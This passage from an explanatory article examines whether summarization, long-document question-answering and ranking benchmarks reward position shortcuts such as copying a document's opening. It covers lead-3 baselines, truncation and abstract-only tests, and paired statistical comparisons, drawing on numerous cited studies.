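| Medical papers (PubMed) | 27.6 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Meeting minutes (AMI) | 11.4 | 11.1 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 32.0 |
| Books (BookSum) | 29.1 | 27.9 | 26.5 | 29.4 | 38.9 |
| Film scripts (MScript) | 6.9 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 24.2 |

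Of these six datasets, only CNN/Daily Mail shows a clear advantage for choosing the first sentences over random ones. Newsroom, a collection of 1.3 million news articles, shows a similar pattern: the first sentences included 37.8% of those the oracle chose, compared with 9.0% for random sentences and 4.4% for the last ones.

In the books row, random sentences score 29.4, slightly better than the opening, middle or end, so the opening's advantage over the middle and end is weak evidence of a lead shortcut. The high random score probably comes from length, since a long extract and a long summary share many common words whatever they are about. A score of 29 on books is therefore a much weaker result than the same score on CNN/Daily Mail would be. The books were so long that Jung and colleagues kept only the first 1,000 sentences of each, out of about 6,700 on average, and only the first 50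 sentences of each summary. The "last" sentences thus come from the early part of a typical book, and their score is little evidence about endings.

For film scripts, the last sentences score 13.4 on ROUGE-1, against 12.1 for the middle and 10.3 for the opening, possibly because a plot summary has to tell how the film ends, while the opening of a script mostly sets the scene. But the last sentences beat random ones by only 0.7 points on the averaged score, and on ROUGE-2 the opening is slightly ahead. The scripts average about 3,000 sentences and the summaries about five, so no position rule has much chance of finding the right ones. Such a benchmark resists position shortcuts, but it may also be too hard for its scores to be informative about the systems tested.

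The best positional rule can differ from lead-3 even when the answers cluster near the start. In *ARTEMIS*, Jha, Bi and colleagues (2020) asked trained judges to summarize 532 Word documents from the web by selecting sentences, first from each paragraph, then from each section, then from the whole document. In the analyzed portion of the data, more than half of the selected sentences came from the first tenth of a document and over 90% from the first half. Yet lead-3 scored only 44.9 on ROUGE-1, compared with 63.9 for the best of three trained networks and 73.3 for one judge's summary scored against the other judges' summaries.

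The first tenth of these documents contains about eight sentences on average, so lead-3 returns less than half of it, and the sentences it returns may be the wrong ones. One document begins with a disclaimer that the content is for reference only, which no judge selected. A classifier given only sentence positions could learn to skip the first sentence and select a few of those that follow. Jha and colleagues did not try one, so their experiment does not show how much of the 19-point gap came from reading the text. At least one of the networks used sentence position as an explicit input. A low lead-3 score therefore does not show that a benchmark is free of position shortcuts.

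### A summarizer with its position feature removed

In *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi?*, Khan, Mohd and colleagues (2026) tested what features other than position add to a Hindi summarizer. They rebuilt a 2020 method that scores every sentence on seven features and extracts the best ones. Besides position, the features include the sentence's length, its proper nouns, how distinctive its words are, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the article. The original method weights all seven equally.

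The team tested it on two news collections: XL-Sum, which uses BBC articles, and ILSUM. Every system returned three sentences. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, out of 100, on 200 test articles from each collection.

| System | XL-Sum | ILSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 22.8 | 52.2 |
| Position feature only | 22.8 | Not reported |
| All seven features | 18.6 | 25.6 |
| All features except position | 18.2 | Not reported |
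| TextRank | 20.4 | 26.8 |
| Three random sentences | 20.0 | 23.3 |

The position-only version matches lead-3 by construction. The position feature gives earlier sentences higher scores, so a system with no other feature returns the first three. Adding the other six features made the result worse, and on XL-Sum the full system scored below random selection. TextRank, an older method that favors sentences resembling many others in the document, also scored below lead-3 on both collections.

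Khan and colleagues then increased the weight of the position feature in steps and tested each setting on separate validation articles. The score rose with every step. The best setting weighted position sixteen times as heavily as the one remaining feature, which in effect made the system copy the opening of the article. They ran this setting once on held-out articles, where it tied with lead-3 on XL-Sum, at 23.1 each, and scored slightly lower on ILSUM, at 51.6 against 52.2.

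One cricket report shows how the other features went wrong. The reference summary said that the second match between India and Bangladesh would start on Friday, which the article's opening also covered. Without the position feature, the system picked three sentences near the end, two of which listed the players in each squad. Such lists are long and full of proper nouns and unusual words, so they score highly on features meant to indicate importance.

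Khan and colleagues conclude that a system cannot score higher on current Hindi benchmarks by finding important content outside the lead. The evidence for this is good on ILSUM, where the lead and the reference share more than 45% of their word pairs by F1, so many references must be close copies of the opening. For XL-Sum, the conclusion seems too strong. Lead-3 beats random selection there by less than three points, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores. The experiment also tried only simple methods that copy sentences, and the failure of two such methods does not show that every method would fail. Simple copying also fails on XSum, which likewise pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, yet trained models that write their own sentences score far above the lead there.

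### How much the metric contributes

Lead-3 does well partly because of how researchers score summaries. See and colleagues point out that a 39-sentence article offers many good choices of three or four highlights, but the dataset has only one reference summary for each article. A system that picks a worthwhile detail from the middle gets credit only if the reference's writer picked it too. The opening facts are more likely to earn credit because more references mention them.

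ROUGE scores also depend on wording. One reference in CNN/Daily Mail reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". See and colleagues note that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a valid summary of the same article but would get a ROUGE score of zero. When a reference reuses phrases from the article, a system that copies sentences is more likely to match them than one that paraphrases.

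Every rule in Jung and colleagues' comparison copies whole sentences, so copying alone does not explain the lead's score. On CNN/Daily Mail, random sentences had a ROUGE-1 of 26.6 and first sentences had 39.1. Position, together with any tendency for opening sentences to be longer or shorter than others, accounts for most of the 12.5-point difference.

Metrics that credit paraphrasing have not reliably helped systems that paraphrase. When See and colleagues used METEOR to give credit for synonyms and paraphrases, all of their models gained more than a point, but lead-3 stayed ahead by 3.5. METEOR may be biased toward lead-3. *SummEval* lists it among several metrics that tended to favor systems that extract sentences, and lead-3's summaries are longer, averaging 87 words against 64 for the pointer-generator.

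Kim's Korean results suggest that a deeper reason lies in the reference summaries, which news outlets' staff routinely edit from the article's lead. One trained model, based on Google's Gemma, tended to paraphrase, and its samples read more fluently than those of the other model, which stayed closer to the source. Yet it scored lower on every measure. On BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, it got 78.3, compared with 81.5 for the other model and 79.7 for lead-3. If the reference is an edited lead, the lead will usually be close to it in meaning as well as in wording. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites evidence that better references bring automatic scores closer to human preferences, which a new metric alone may not do.

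### Whether a lead is simply a good news summary

A defender of these benchmarks could argue that lead-3 scores well because its summaries are good. Journalists put the main facts at the top, so the first three sentences may be about as good a summary as a short news story allows. Testing this argument requires asking people to judge the summaries without comparing them to the references.

In *SummEval*, three experts who had written about summarization rated summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency and relevance. Consistency means that the summary's facts agree with the article, and relevance means that the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest.

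| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| Pointer-generator | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| Pegasus | 4.09 | 4.85 | 4.79 | 4.27 |

These ratings support much of the reply. The experts preferred the lead to the pointer-generator on all four qualities, so the lead deserved its higher ROUGE score. They also rated it close to BART and Pegasus, two of the strongest models of the time. The lead has an advantage on three of the qualities because a journalist wrote the sentences to be read in that order and copying them adds no errors. Relevance, the fourth quality, is the best measure of content choice, and the lead scored only 0.13 points below the best model on it.

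The lead also beat the reference summaries, which shows that CNN/Daily Mail has poor references, not that a careful human writer could do no better than a lead. Many references were incoherent because they consisted of bullet points run together into a paragraph. Some contained links or teasers for other stories, which the experts treated as invented facts.

Other human judgments suggest that summaries could still improve. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) counted errors in the summaries that ten systems produced for 150 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Lead-3 ranked fourth on ROUGE-1 and had no errors that contradicted the source. But it had 329 "addition" errors (unnecessary material), the most of any system, compared with 135 for BART. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human raters found human-written summaries more informative and more faithful than those of five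 language models, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. That study did not rate leads, but it suggests that the models that narrowly beat the lead in 2020 were not close to human performance either.

A lead is a good summary of many news stories, and a product that displays one may serve its readers well. But this makes CNN/Daily Mail a worse test of whether a system uses the whole article. Expert readers also gave three copied sentences nearly the same ratings as a top model's output, so ROUGE's quirks don't fully explain the lead's high score, and a better metric would do little to fix the benchmark. Even careful human scoring of these articles would do little to distinguish a system that uses the full text from one that uses only the first three sentences.

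## Comparing a shortened document with the full one

A truncation test measures how much a system's score drops when most of the document is removed. Researchers run the same system on the full documents and on shortened copies, keeping the questions, instructions and scoring the same, and compare the two scores. A position-only baseline can't measure this drop because it doesn't use the document's words.

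Benchmark designers choose which text to keep based on the shortcut they suspect. A head cut keeps only the opening, and a tail cut keeps only the ending. A head-and-tail cut keeps some of each and removes the middle. Removing the opening and keeping the rest is also useful, because a document may repeat its main points, which could let a system do well on either portion alone.

### What equal and unequal scores can mean

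Suppose a system tested on the hypothetical benchmark of 400 documents correctly answers 90% of the questions whose evidence it is given, wherever that evidence lies, and none of the others. It scores 90% on full documents and 45% when given only the first two of the ten parts, which hold half of the answers. The drop shows that the system was using text from the other eight parts.

Now suppose another system ignores everything after the second part. It scores 45% on both the full and the shortened documents, even though half of the answers are in the text it ignores. The better system would also get equal scores, 90% on each version, if all 400 answers were in the first two parts. So equal scores may mean that the rest of the document is unnecessary, or that the system can't use it. How high the scores are rarely shows which explanation is correct, because in a real benchmark that also depends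 on how hard the questions are.

Two extra runs help to separate these explanations, one with no document and one with better-chosen text. *CoRA-Bench* (Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues, 2026) reports both for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on four sets of long inputs. The head-and-tail cut kept 32,000 tokens. Programs that select passages relevant to the question had the same limit, and the last column of the table gives their best score. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

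| Benchmark | Full text | No text | Head and tail | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOONG (financial reports) | 72.4 | 0.0 | 78.7 | 75.6 |
| LongMemEval (chat histories) | 63.2 | 10.3 | 25.3 | 71.1 |
| BABILong (facts scattered through books) | 31.1 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 48.1 |
| NoLiMa (one hidden sentence) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.4 |

On LOONG, the model scored six points higher with only the head and tail of the text than with all of it, and it got nothing right without the text. We would expect this pattern from a position shortcut. However, the test had only 75 questions, all of one type. The six-point difference is about five questions and may be chance.

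NoLiMa also produced nearly equal scores for the full and shortened text, but for a different reason. Its questions share few words with the sentence that answers them, and the model almost never found that sentence among some 128,000 tokens. When a selection program shortened the text instead, the model answered 27% of the questions, so the full text contained evidence that the model could use but had missed. Anyone who compared only the first two scores, 0.6 and 0.0, could have concluded that the middle of the document didn't matter.

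A higher score on the full text is easier to interpret. *LooGLE v2* (2025), another long-document benchmark, includes a test that removes the middle of each input and then restores it in steps. As the input limit rose from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose from 16.0 to 24.2. *LooGLE v2* presents this as evidence that the model uses information from the middle, which seems right. But the model had already reached two thirds of its final score at an eighth of the limit, and some of those 16 points may have come from guessing.

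A system can also match its full-text score without taking a position shortcut. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored long inputs as files and let a model open any part of them, a little at a time. On seven benchmarks, this changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by between −0.4 and +40.0 percentage points compared with feeding in the whole input, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. The result shows that a long input may need only a little reading if a system can find the right part. It does not show that the answers were at the edges, because the models could search anywhere in the files. The models also gained search tools and could take several steps, so the visible text was not the only thing that changed.

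Even the "full document" in such comparisons is sometimes truncated. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, cuts the end off documents that exceed a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. For a model with a small window, the reported score is then partly based on only the beginnings of documents. Anyone running a truncation test should record how much text reached the system in both conditions.

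### An early result that stayed ambiguous

The Children's Book Test (2016) seemed to require reading a whole passage. Each item gives a system 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, the 21st with one word missing, and ten candidate words to fill the gap. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested a memory network, an early type of neural network that stores pieces of a passage and looks them up. They gave it either all 20 sentences or only the last.

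| Missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% |

For named entities and prepositions, accuracy with only the last sentence was as high as with the whole passage, or higher. It was four points lower for verbs and seven points lower for common nouns. Kaushik and Lipton state in their abstract that only the last sentence is needed for comparable accuracy, though their discussion limits this to "some models".

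The narrower claim is better because the memory network performed poorly. With the full passage, another network in the same study, the Gated Attention Reader, got 74.9% of named entities right, more than three times the memory network's score. The other 19 sentences may have held plenty of evidence that the memory network could not use. Checking this would require testing the Gated Attention Reader on the last sentence alone, but Kaushik and Lipton reported that comparison only for the memory network. These results are outdated for current models, but Kaushik and Lipton's advice to measure how much context each model needs still holds.

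### How one team settled the question for ranking

Boytsov and colleagues found the same ambiguity in document ranking and built a dataset to resolve it. They tested more than 20 models that reorder search results. Some process a long document directly, and others split it into chunks and combine the results. The team compared each model with a version of itself that received at most the first 512 tokens. They trained nearly every version three times from different random starting points, because chance variation in training can change a score by a few percent.

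The main metric was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/*r* over all queries, where *r* is the rank of the first relevant document. On MS MARCO, three years of a related ranking competition, and a collection of news and government documents called Robust04, no model had an average relative gain of more than about 5% from the longer text. PARADE Attention, which combines chunks by learned weights, had the largest average gain. On MS MARCO it raised MRR from 0.394 to 0.416 but ran 2.5 times slower. One model did 7% worse with long documents than with short ones.

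Comparing each model with its own shortened version showed how much the extra text helped. Longformer, a model designed for long inputs, had an MRR of 0.412 on MS MARCO, nearly 5% above the truncated version of BERT, an older and widely used model. Longformer still scored 0.404 when it saw only the first 512 tokens, so most of its advantage over BERT came from being a better model in general rather than from the extra text.

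The gains might have been small because the models could not use later text, or because later text had little to add when most relevant passages start near the top of the page, as the team's position counts indicated. Boytsov and colleagues did not think equal scores alone could show which explanation was right, so they built MS MARCO FarRelevant, a collection in which the opening never contains the answer.

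Each FarRelevant document consists of short MS MARCO passages. It opens with more than 512 tokens of irrelevant passages, followed by the one relevant passage mixed in among more irrelevant ones, up to a total of 1,431 tokens. Each query has exactly one relevant document. The researchers tested models they had trained only on ordinary MS MARCO, then trained them further on 50,000 FarRelevant queries and tested them again. The table gives MRR for some of the models.

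| Model | MS MARCO | FarRelevant before further training | FarRelevant after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first 512 tokens only | 0.394 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| MaxP (takes the best chunk's score) | 0.392 | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| PARADE Attention | 0.416 | 0.300 | 0.337 |
| PARADE Transformer | 0.419 | 0.243 | 0.419 |
| Longformer | 0.412 | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| MosaicBERT | 0.421 | 0.120 | 0.397 |

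Each model reordered 100 candidate documents. If the relevant one were equally likely to land at any rank, the expected MRR would be (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100)/100 = 0.052, and the team measured the same value when they shuffled the candidates. The truncated version of BERT scored 0.016 before further training, which is below chance. It probably ranked documents higher when their openings happened to resemble the query, but in FarRelevant the relevant passage is never in the opening. Further training raised its score only to 0.090.

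The other models had scored within a few hundredths of each other on MS MARCO, but their scores varied widely here. After further training, all of those in the table scored at least 0.328, and PARADE Transformer, which combines chunks with a small second network, reached 0.419. They could therefore use text beyond token 512, so a general inability to do so can't explain their small gains on the standard collections. The layout of those collections is the better explanation.

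But the models' abilities also played a part. Longformer scored 0.233 on FarRelevant after ordinary training on MS MARCO and 0.399 after training on late passages, so the ordinary training had left it worse at finding late passages than it could have been. That weakness would also have reduced its gains on the standard collections wherever a relevant passage came late. The benchmark's skew seems to have hidden the value of long documents both by making them less necessary and by training models to neglect them. Boytsov and colleagues also found that RankGPT, which prompts commercial language models to rank documents, performed at chance level on FarRelevant.

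FarRelevant's documents are artificial. Real pages do not jump between unrelated passages, and a model might find a passage more or less easily when the surrounding text is on the same subject. The 1,431-token limit is also short by current standards. To check whether it had hidden larger gains, the team gave PARADE Attention between one and six chunks of ordinary documents. The average gain over one chunk was 3.2% with two chunks, peaked at 4.3% with four, and was 4.0% with six, so more text would have changed little on the standard collections.

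### Why a blind cut mixes two effects

Shortening a document removes evidence, which lowers the score, but it also removes clutter, which may raise it. In *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs*, Wu, Iso and colleagues (2023) found that removing clutter can help when GPT-4 grades summaries. When GPT-4 graded the factual consistency of government report summaries, the correlation between its grades and human ones was 0.33 with the full report (or as much as fit in 8,000 tokens) and 0.62 with the best selection of sentences. Keeping only the opening worked about as well as other selections for scientific papers, but much worse for government reports and stories.

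Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, separated the two effects by shortening the same inputs in two ways. The blind method removes the middle of the prompt, whatever it contains, and keeps α*L*/2 from each end, where *L* is the prompt's length and α is the fraction to keep. The distractor-aware method finds the text needed for the answer and removes only other text, known as distractors. Both methods kept 75%, 50% or 25% of each prompt.

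To do this, Arjmandi needed benchmarks in which a program can identify the evidence. BABILong hides simple statements, such as who went to which place, in passages from old books. The statements use only four names, six places, three objects and a small set of verbs, so a search pattern can find them. In versions of the benchmark without book text, the pattern matched every sentence. The distractor-aware method keeps all these statements and trims the book text between them.

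In GraphWalks, a model is given a list of one-way links between nodes and must find which nodes can be reached from a starting node in a certain number of steps. To shorten the list, a program marks every node within that number of steps from the start. It keeps all links that leave a marked node and can drop the rest, since no route to a correct answer uses them. Arjmandi recomputed the answers from the shortened lists and got the official answer for all 550 items, at every level of shortening.

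The experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Anthropic's Claude model on 240 BABILong items and 50 GraphWalks items. The table shows how the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when the models received a quarter of the prompt instead of all of it.

| Model | BABILong, blind | BABILong, distractor-aware | GraphWalks, blind | GraphWalks, distractor-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
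| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.14 | +0.08 | −0.35 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.18 | +0.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.43 | +0.01 | −0.41 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.61 | +0.02 | −0.40 | +0.04 |

After the blind cut, GPT-5.5 lost about two thirds of its BABILong score of 0.92. When Arjmandi kept the statements and removed book text instead, the model's score hardly changed, so the missing evidence had caused the drop rather than the shorter prompt. After the blind cut to a quarter, only 0.8% of BABILong items still had all their statements, and only 26% of GraphWalks items still had the links needed for the right answer.

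The 0.8% somewhat overstates the damage. Many BABILong questions depend on only one or two of the statements, so an item can lose some and remain answerable. A guess among six places would also be right about one time in six. GPT-5.5 still answered 31% of the questions correctly after the blind cut. A quarter of the BABILong items contained no book text, so the distractor-aware method presumably removed almost nothing from them, which makes the two kinds of shortening less equal than the percentages make them look.

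For the smaller Claude models, removing clutter raised scores while losing evidence lowered them. Haiku's BABILong score fell by 0.14 with the blind cut and rose by 0.08 with the distractor-aware one. If removing clutter raised the score by about 0.08 in both cases, losing the evidence lowered it by about 0.22. On a benchmark where the two effects were the same size, a blind cut would leave the score unchanged, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the model didn't need the middle.

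Arjmandi attributes the flat results for Opus and GPT-5.5 on BABILong to both models having already reached their ceiling. This is plausible for GPT-5.5, but Opus scored only about 0.72 with the full text. It got half or fewer of the longest items right on BABILong's two harder tasks, and removing the clutter did not help there either. Its remaining errors probably come from trouble combining the statements rather than finding them.

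Identifying the evidence can also go wrong. A third benchmark, MRCR, requires a model to reproduce a particular earlier reply from a long conversation. The distractor-aware method kept the requests and replies that seemed necessary, but Sonnet's score fell by 0.11. Arjmandi suspects that the surrounding conversation had been useful too. A fourth benchmark, Oolong, requires the model to count items throughout the text, so all of it is relevant. Arjmandi recomputed the right answer for whatever text remained and found no significant change with either method.

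A blind cut is still useful for checking a benchmark. GPT-5.5's drop of 0.61 on BABILong shows that the model could not get by on openings and endings there. The drop would be misleading only as a measure of how well the model handles prompts of different lengths. An unchanged score after a blind cut needs further checking, and a good way to do that is to remove the clutter while keeping the evidence.

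### Testing the difference on the same items

Because a truncation test uses the same questions twice, researchers should compare the two results question by question. Suppose another system answers 240 of the 400 questions correctly with the full documents and 220 with shortened ones. The results might break down like this:

| | Right with short document | Wrong with short document |
|---|---|---|
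| Right with full document | 210 | 30 |
| Wrong with full document | 10 | 150 |

Of the 400 questions, 360 had the same outcome in both runs, so they give no evidence about the effect of the cut. Among the 40 that changed, 30 favored the full document. If the cut made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 30 to 10 or worse would occur only about 0.2% of the time. An unpaired test, which treats the scores of 60% and 55% as if they came from unrelated sets of questions, would put the probability of a gap this large at about 15% because it counts the variation in difficulty between questions as noise.

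When scores are fractions, such as F1, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test does a similar job. It ranks the per-question differences by absolute size and compares the total rank of the gains with that of the losses. Arjmandi used this test together with a paired bootstrap, which estimates how precise an average difference is. The bootstrap draws questions at random with repeats allowed, keeps both scores for each question together, and recomputes the average difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. For the hypothetical system, with a measured difference of 5 percentage points, the interval would run from about 2 to 8 points.

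Truncation studies tend to make many comparisons, since each model, benchmark and length adds another. If a team runs 20 independent tests and no real differences exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one *p*-value will fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. Holm's correction guards against this. With *m* tests, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. The hypothetical system's *p*-value, 0.0022, would pass as the smallest of 20 but not as the smallest of 30.

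One of Arjmandi's results was no longer significant after Holm's correction. Haiku gained 0.08 on GraphWalks with the distractor-aware method, and the bootstrap interval of 0.02 to 0.16 excluded zero, but the corrected *p*-value was 0.88. The caution seems justified, because Haiku's two scores on the full GraphWalks prompts, which should have been the same, were 0.58 and 0.54. Pardawala and colleagues did not correct their comparisons and call them exploratory for that reason. Their largest differences would probably survive correction, but those based on the five LOONG questions may not.

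A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. MS MARCO's main test set has 5,193 queries, enough for Boytsov and colleagues to detect Longformer's 1.9% gain from long documents at the 1% significance level. A nonsignificant difference does not show that two scores are equal, particularly with only 50 or 75 questions. A team that wants to claim the rest of the document made no difference should decide beforehand the largest gap it would ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. GPT-5.5's change of 0.02 on BABILong would pass with a limit of 0.05, since its interval runs from −0.013 to 0.046.

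## Testing whether the abstract or a summary is enough

An abstract-only test compares a system's score when it is given the full document with its score when it is given only the abstract or another summary. The result can differ from that of a head cut because an abstract condenses findings from the whole paper. A system given only a 200-word abstract may be able to answer a question about an experiment on page nine.

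### Four versions of the same paper

A useful design is to ask the system every question four times: with only the title, with the abstract, with the body but no abstract, and with the full text. All four versions include the title to identify the paper.

If the questions are multiple-choice, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among *m* options on the rest. Its expected score *s* is

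*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*,

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*s* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

A system that scores 55% from the abstract on four-option questions can therefore answer about (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 40% of them without guessing. With 400 questions, it would answer 160 without guessing and get 60 of the other 240 right by chance, for a total of 220. If it scores 40% from the title, it can answer 20% without guessing. The abstract thus adds 20 points, although the raw scores differ by only 15. The table extends this hypothetical example to all four versions.

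| Text supplied | Raw score | Share known after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Title only | 40% | 20% |
| Abstract | 55% | 40% |
| Body without abstract | 82% | 76% |
| Full text | 85% | 80% |

The title-only score reflects what the system can work out from the title, the question and the answer options, or remembers from its training. The full text scored 40 points higher than the abstract, and that difference is the share of questions for which this system needed the body. Adding the abstract to the title raised the score by 20 points, but the body alone scored only 4 points below the full text, so the body can replace the abstract for 16 of those 20 points.

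Deleting the abstracts doesn't repair a benchmark, because authors usually restate their main findings in the introduction and conclusion. A system that reads only those sections can still answer most of the questions the abstract would have answered. Someone who saw only the 76% might take it as proof that the system had worked through the methods and results. A stricter test also removes the introduction and conclusion, or supplies only the introduction to see how many questions the system can still answer.

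The guessing correction assumes that a system either knows an answer or has no idea. A system that could rule out two of the four options on every question, but knew nothing more, would score 50%, and the formula would give 33% as the share of answers it knew. The correction also works only on averages. In the example, 60 of the 220 correct answers from the abstract were luck, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the abstract contains the information needed for that question.

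### What the question writers had read

The result of an abstract-only test depends heavily on what the question writers could see. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced QASPER, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing. The 25 question writers, all regular readers of such papers, saw only a paper's title and abstract, and were told to ask questions that these did not answer but the rest of the paper probably would. A separate group of 51 people then read the papers, answered the questions and marked the evidence.

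Dasigi and colleagues tested a neural network that could process nearly all of the papers in full. They gave it either the question alone or the question with one of three amounts of text. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on the test set. Extractive answers are copied from the paper, and the human scores are low estimates.

| Input | Extractive | Yes or no | Unanswerable | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
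| Question only | 5.9 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 22.5 |
| With abstract | 8.0 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 22.3 |
| With introduction | 6.6 | 67.3 | 78.1 | 24.1 |
| With full text | 31.0 | 70.3 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| Human | 58.9 | 79.0 | 69.4 | 60.9 |

Overall, the network scored no higher with the abstract than with the question alone, as the writing rule intended. The full text added about ten points, but this understates how much the network needed the paper, because some questions didn't require it. The network could score in the sixties on yes-or-no questions without any text. It also did much better on unanswerable questions with little or no text, probably because it had learned to reply "unanswerable" when its input was that short. On extractive questions, which are a cleaner test, the score rose from 8 with the abstract to 31 with the full text. The network was well below human level, but it could find answers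 when they were in its input, so its weakness doesn't explain the low score with the abstract.

QASPER's method limits the questions it collects, because people who have read only an abstract tend to ask questions the abstract suggests. In a sample of 200 questions, a third were general enough to fit most papers in the field, such as which datasets a paper used. The question writers could not ask about an odd result in an appendix unless they knew it was there.

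The method may also favor early evidence, because annotators had to choose earlier paragraphs when several answered a question equally well. Still, the opening was not a useful shortcut, since always choosing the first paragraph as evidence scored 0.3 out of 100, compared with 1.3 for a random paragraph. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) found that, of the QASPER questions suited to its retrieval test, 43% cite more than one paragraph of evidence, and a word-matching search ranked a correct passage first for only 22.7%.

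NarrativeQA, by contrast, took its questions from summaries. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) matched 1,567 books and film scripts with plot summaries from Wikipedia. The stories average about 60,000 tokens and the summaries about 650. The question writers saw only the summaries but were told to imagine testing students who had read the story and not the summary. Collecting 46,765 questions would have been impractical if the writers had had to read whole books, and the team also hoped that writers who never saw the story would not build questions around single sentences in it.

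A summary is bound to be enough for questions written this way. Other annotators who received the summaries judged all but 2.3% of the questions answerable. A network that answers by selecting a span of text had a ROUGE-L of 36.3 with the summaries but only 6.2 with the full stories. A network that received no text scored 13.2.

The drop from 36.3 to 6.2 has several causes. The networks of the time could not process a whole story, so a search program first picked out chunks of 200 words, and it may often have picked the wrong ones. The wording of the stories is also harder to match to the questions and answers. One question asks how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*. In the summary, Dana "has had a son, Oscar", whereas in the script a man makes faces at a baby and tells her, "That's a good-looking kid you got there". About 44% of the reference answers appear word for word in the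 summaries, compared with 30% in the stories.

*TVShowGuess* (2022), a later test of story comprehension, argues that questions written from summaries need little reasoning because the story must state the evidence explicitly. The Oscar question seems to be a counterexample. Kočiský and colleagues also checked three films by hand, a small sample, and found that most questions required reading at least several paragraphs.

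NarrativeQA can test the reading of long stories only if the system has no access to the summaries. *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021) explicitly defines its task as if the summaries did not exist. It is harder to ensure this for a current language model, which may have been trained on the Wikipedia pages the summaries came from.

LitQA2 is a set of questions about biology research. Each answer is meant to be in the full text of a particular paper but not in its abstract. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces a successor, LitQA3, and describes both sets as requiring a system to find specific papers and reason over their full text.

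An abstract-only run could check whether the questions meet this standard, but a common way of using LitQA2 omits it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested several language models with the question alone and then with a search tool that held all of the relevant papers. The tool greatly raised accuracy, which shows that the models needed the papers. But the tool covered both abstracts and bodies, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. A third run with only the abstracts in the tool would show how much they help on their own.

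The guessing correction can also understate how many LitQA2 questions a system can answer. According to *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), each of the 248 multiple-choice questions has an "insufficient information" option, which is graded as "unsure" except where it is the right answer. A system that picks this option whenever it can't answer isn't guessing, so the correction would lower its score for guesses it didn't make. LitQA3 avoids this problem by asking for written answers.

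Question writers who read the whole paper may still ask about the parts that are easiest to remember or find. *SciDQA* (Singh, Sarkar and Cohan, 2024) reports that 30% of the question-answer pairs in QASA, whose writers worked from full papers, come only from introductions and abstracts.

### Filtering out what the abstract repeats

Benchmark builders can also automatically screen out sentences that repeat the abstract. In a retrieval diagnostic released in 2026, a system is given one sentence from a scientific paper and must find that paper among 9,749 candidates. The 1,000 query sentences come from the middle third of their papers, to avoid introductions and conclusions. A sentence qualifies only if its trigram overlap with the abstract is at most 0.2.

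If trigrams are runs of three neighboring words, the overlap is the share of the sentence's trigrams that also occur in the abstract. Suppose an abstract contains this sentence:

"The new coating cut corrosion by half over two winters."

The body of the paper has a similar one:

"In trials on steel panels at three harbors, the new coating cut corrosion by half."

The body sentence has 15 words and therefore 13 trigrams. Five of them, from "the new coating" to "corrosion by half", also occur in the abstract. If there are no other matches, the overlap is 5/13 = 0.38, and the filter rejects the sentence.

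Now suppose the authors had put the same finding differently:

"Panels painted with our mixture lost only 50% as much metal to rust as untreated ones did."

This sentence has 15 trigrams, and none of them occur in the abstract's sentence, so it passes the filter even though the abstract reports the same fact. A retriever that compares meanings could match the two sentences without using the body of the paper. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the overlap is already zero. Catching such a sentence takes a person or a model that can judge whether the abstract implies it.

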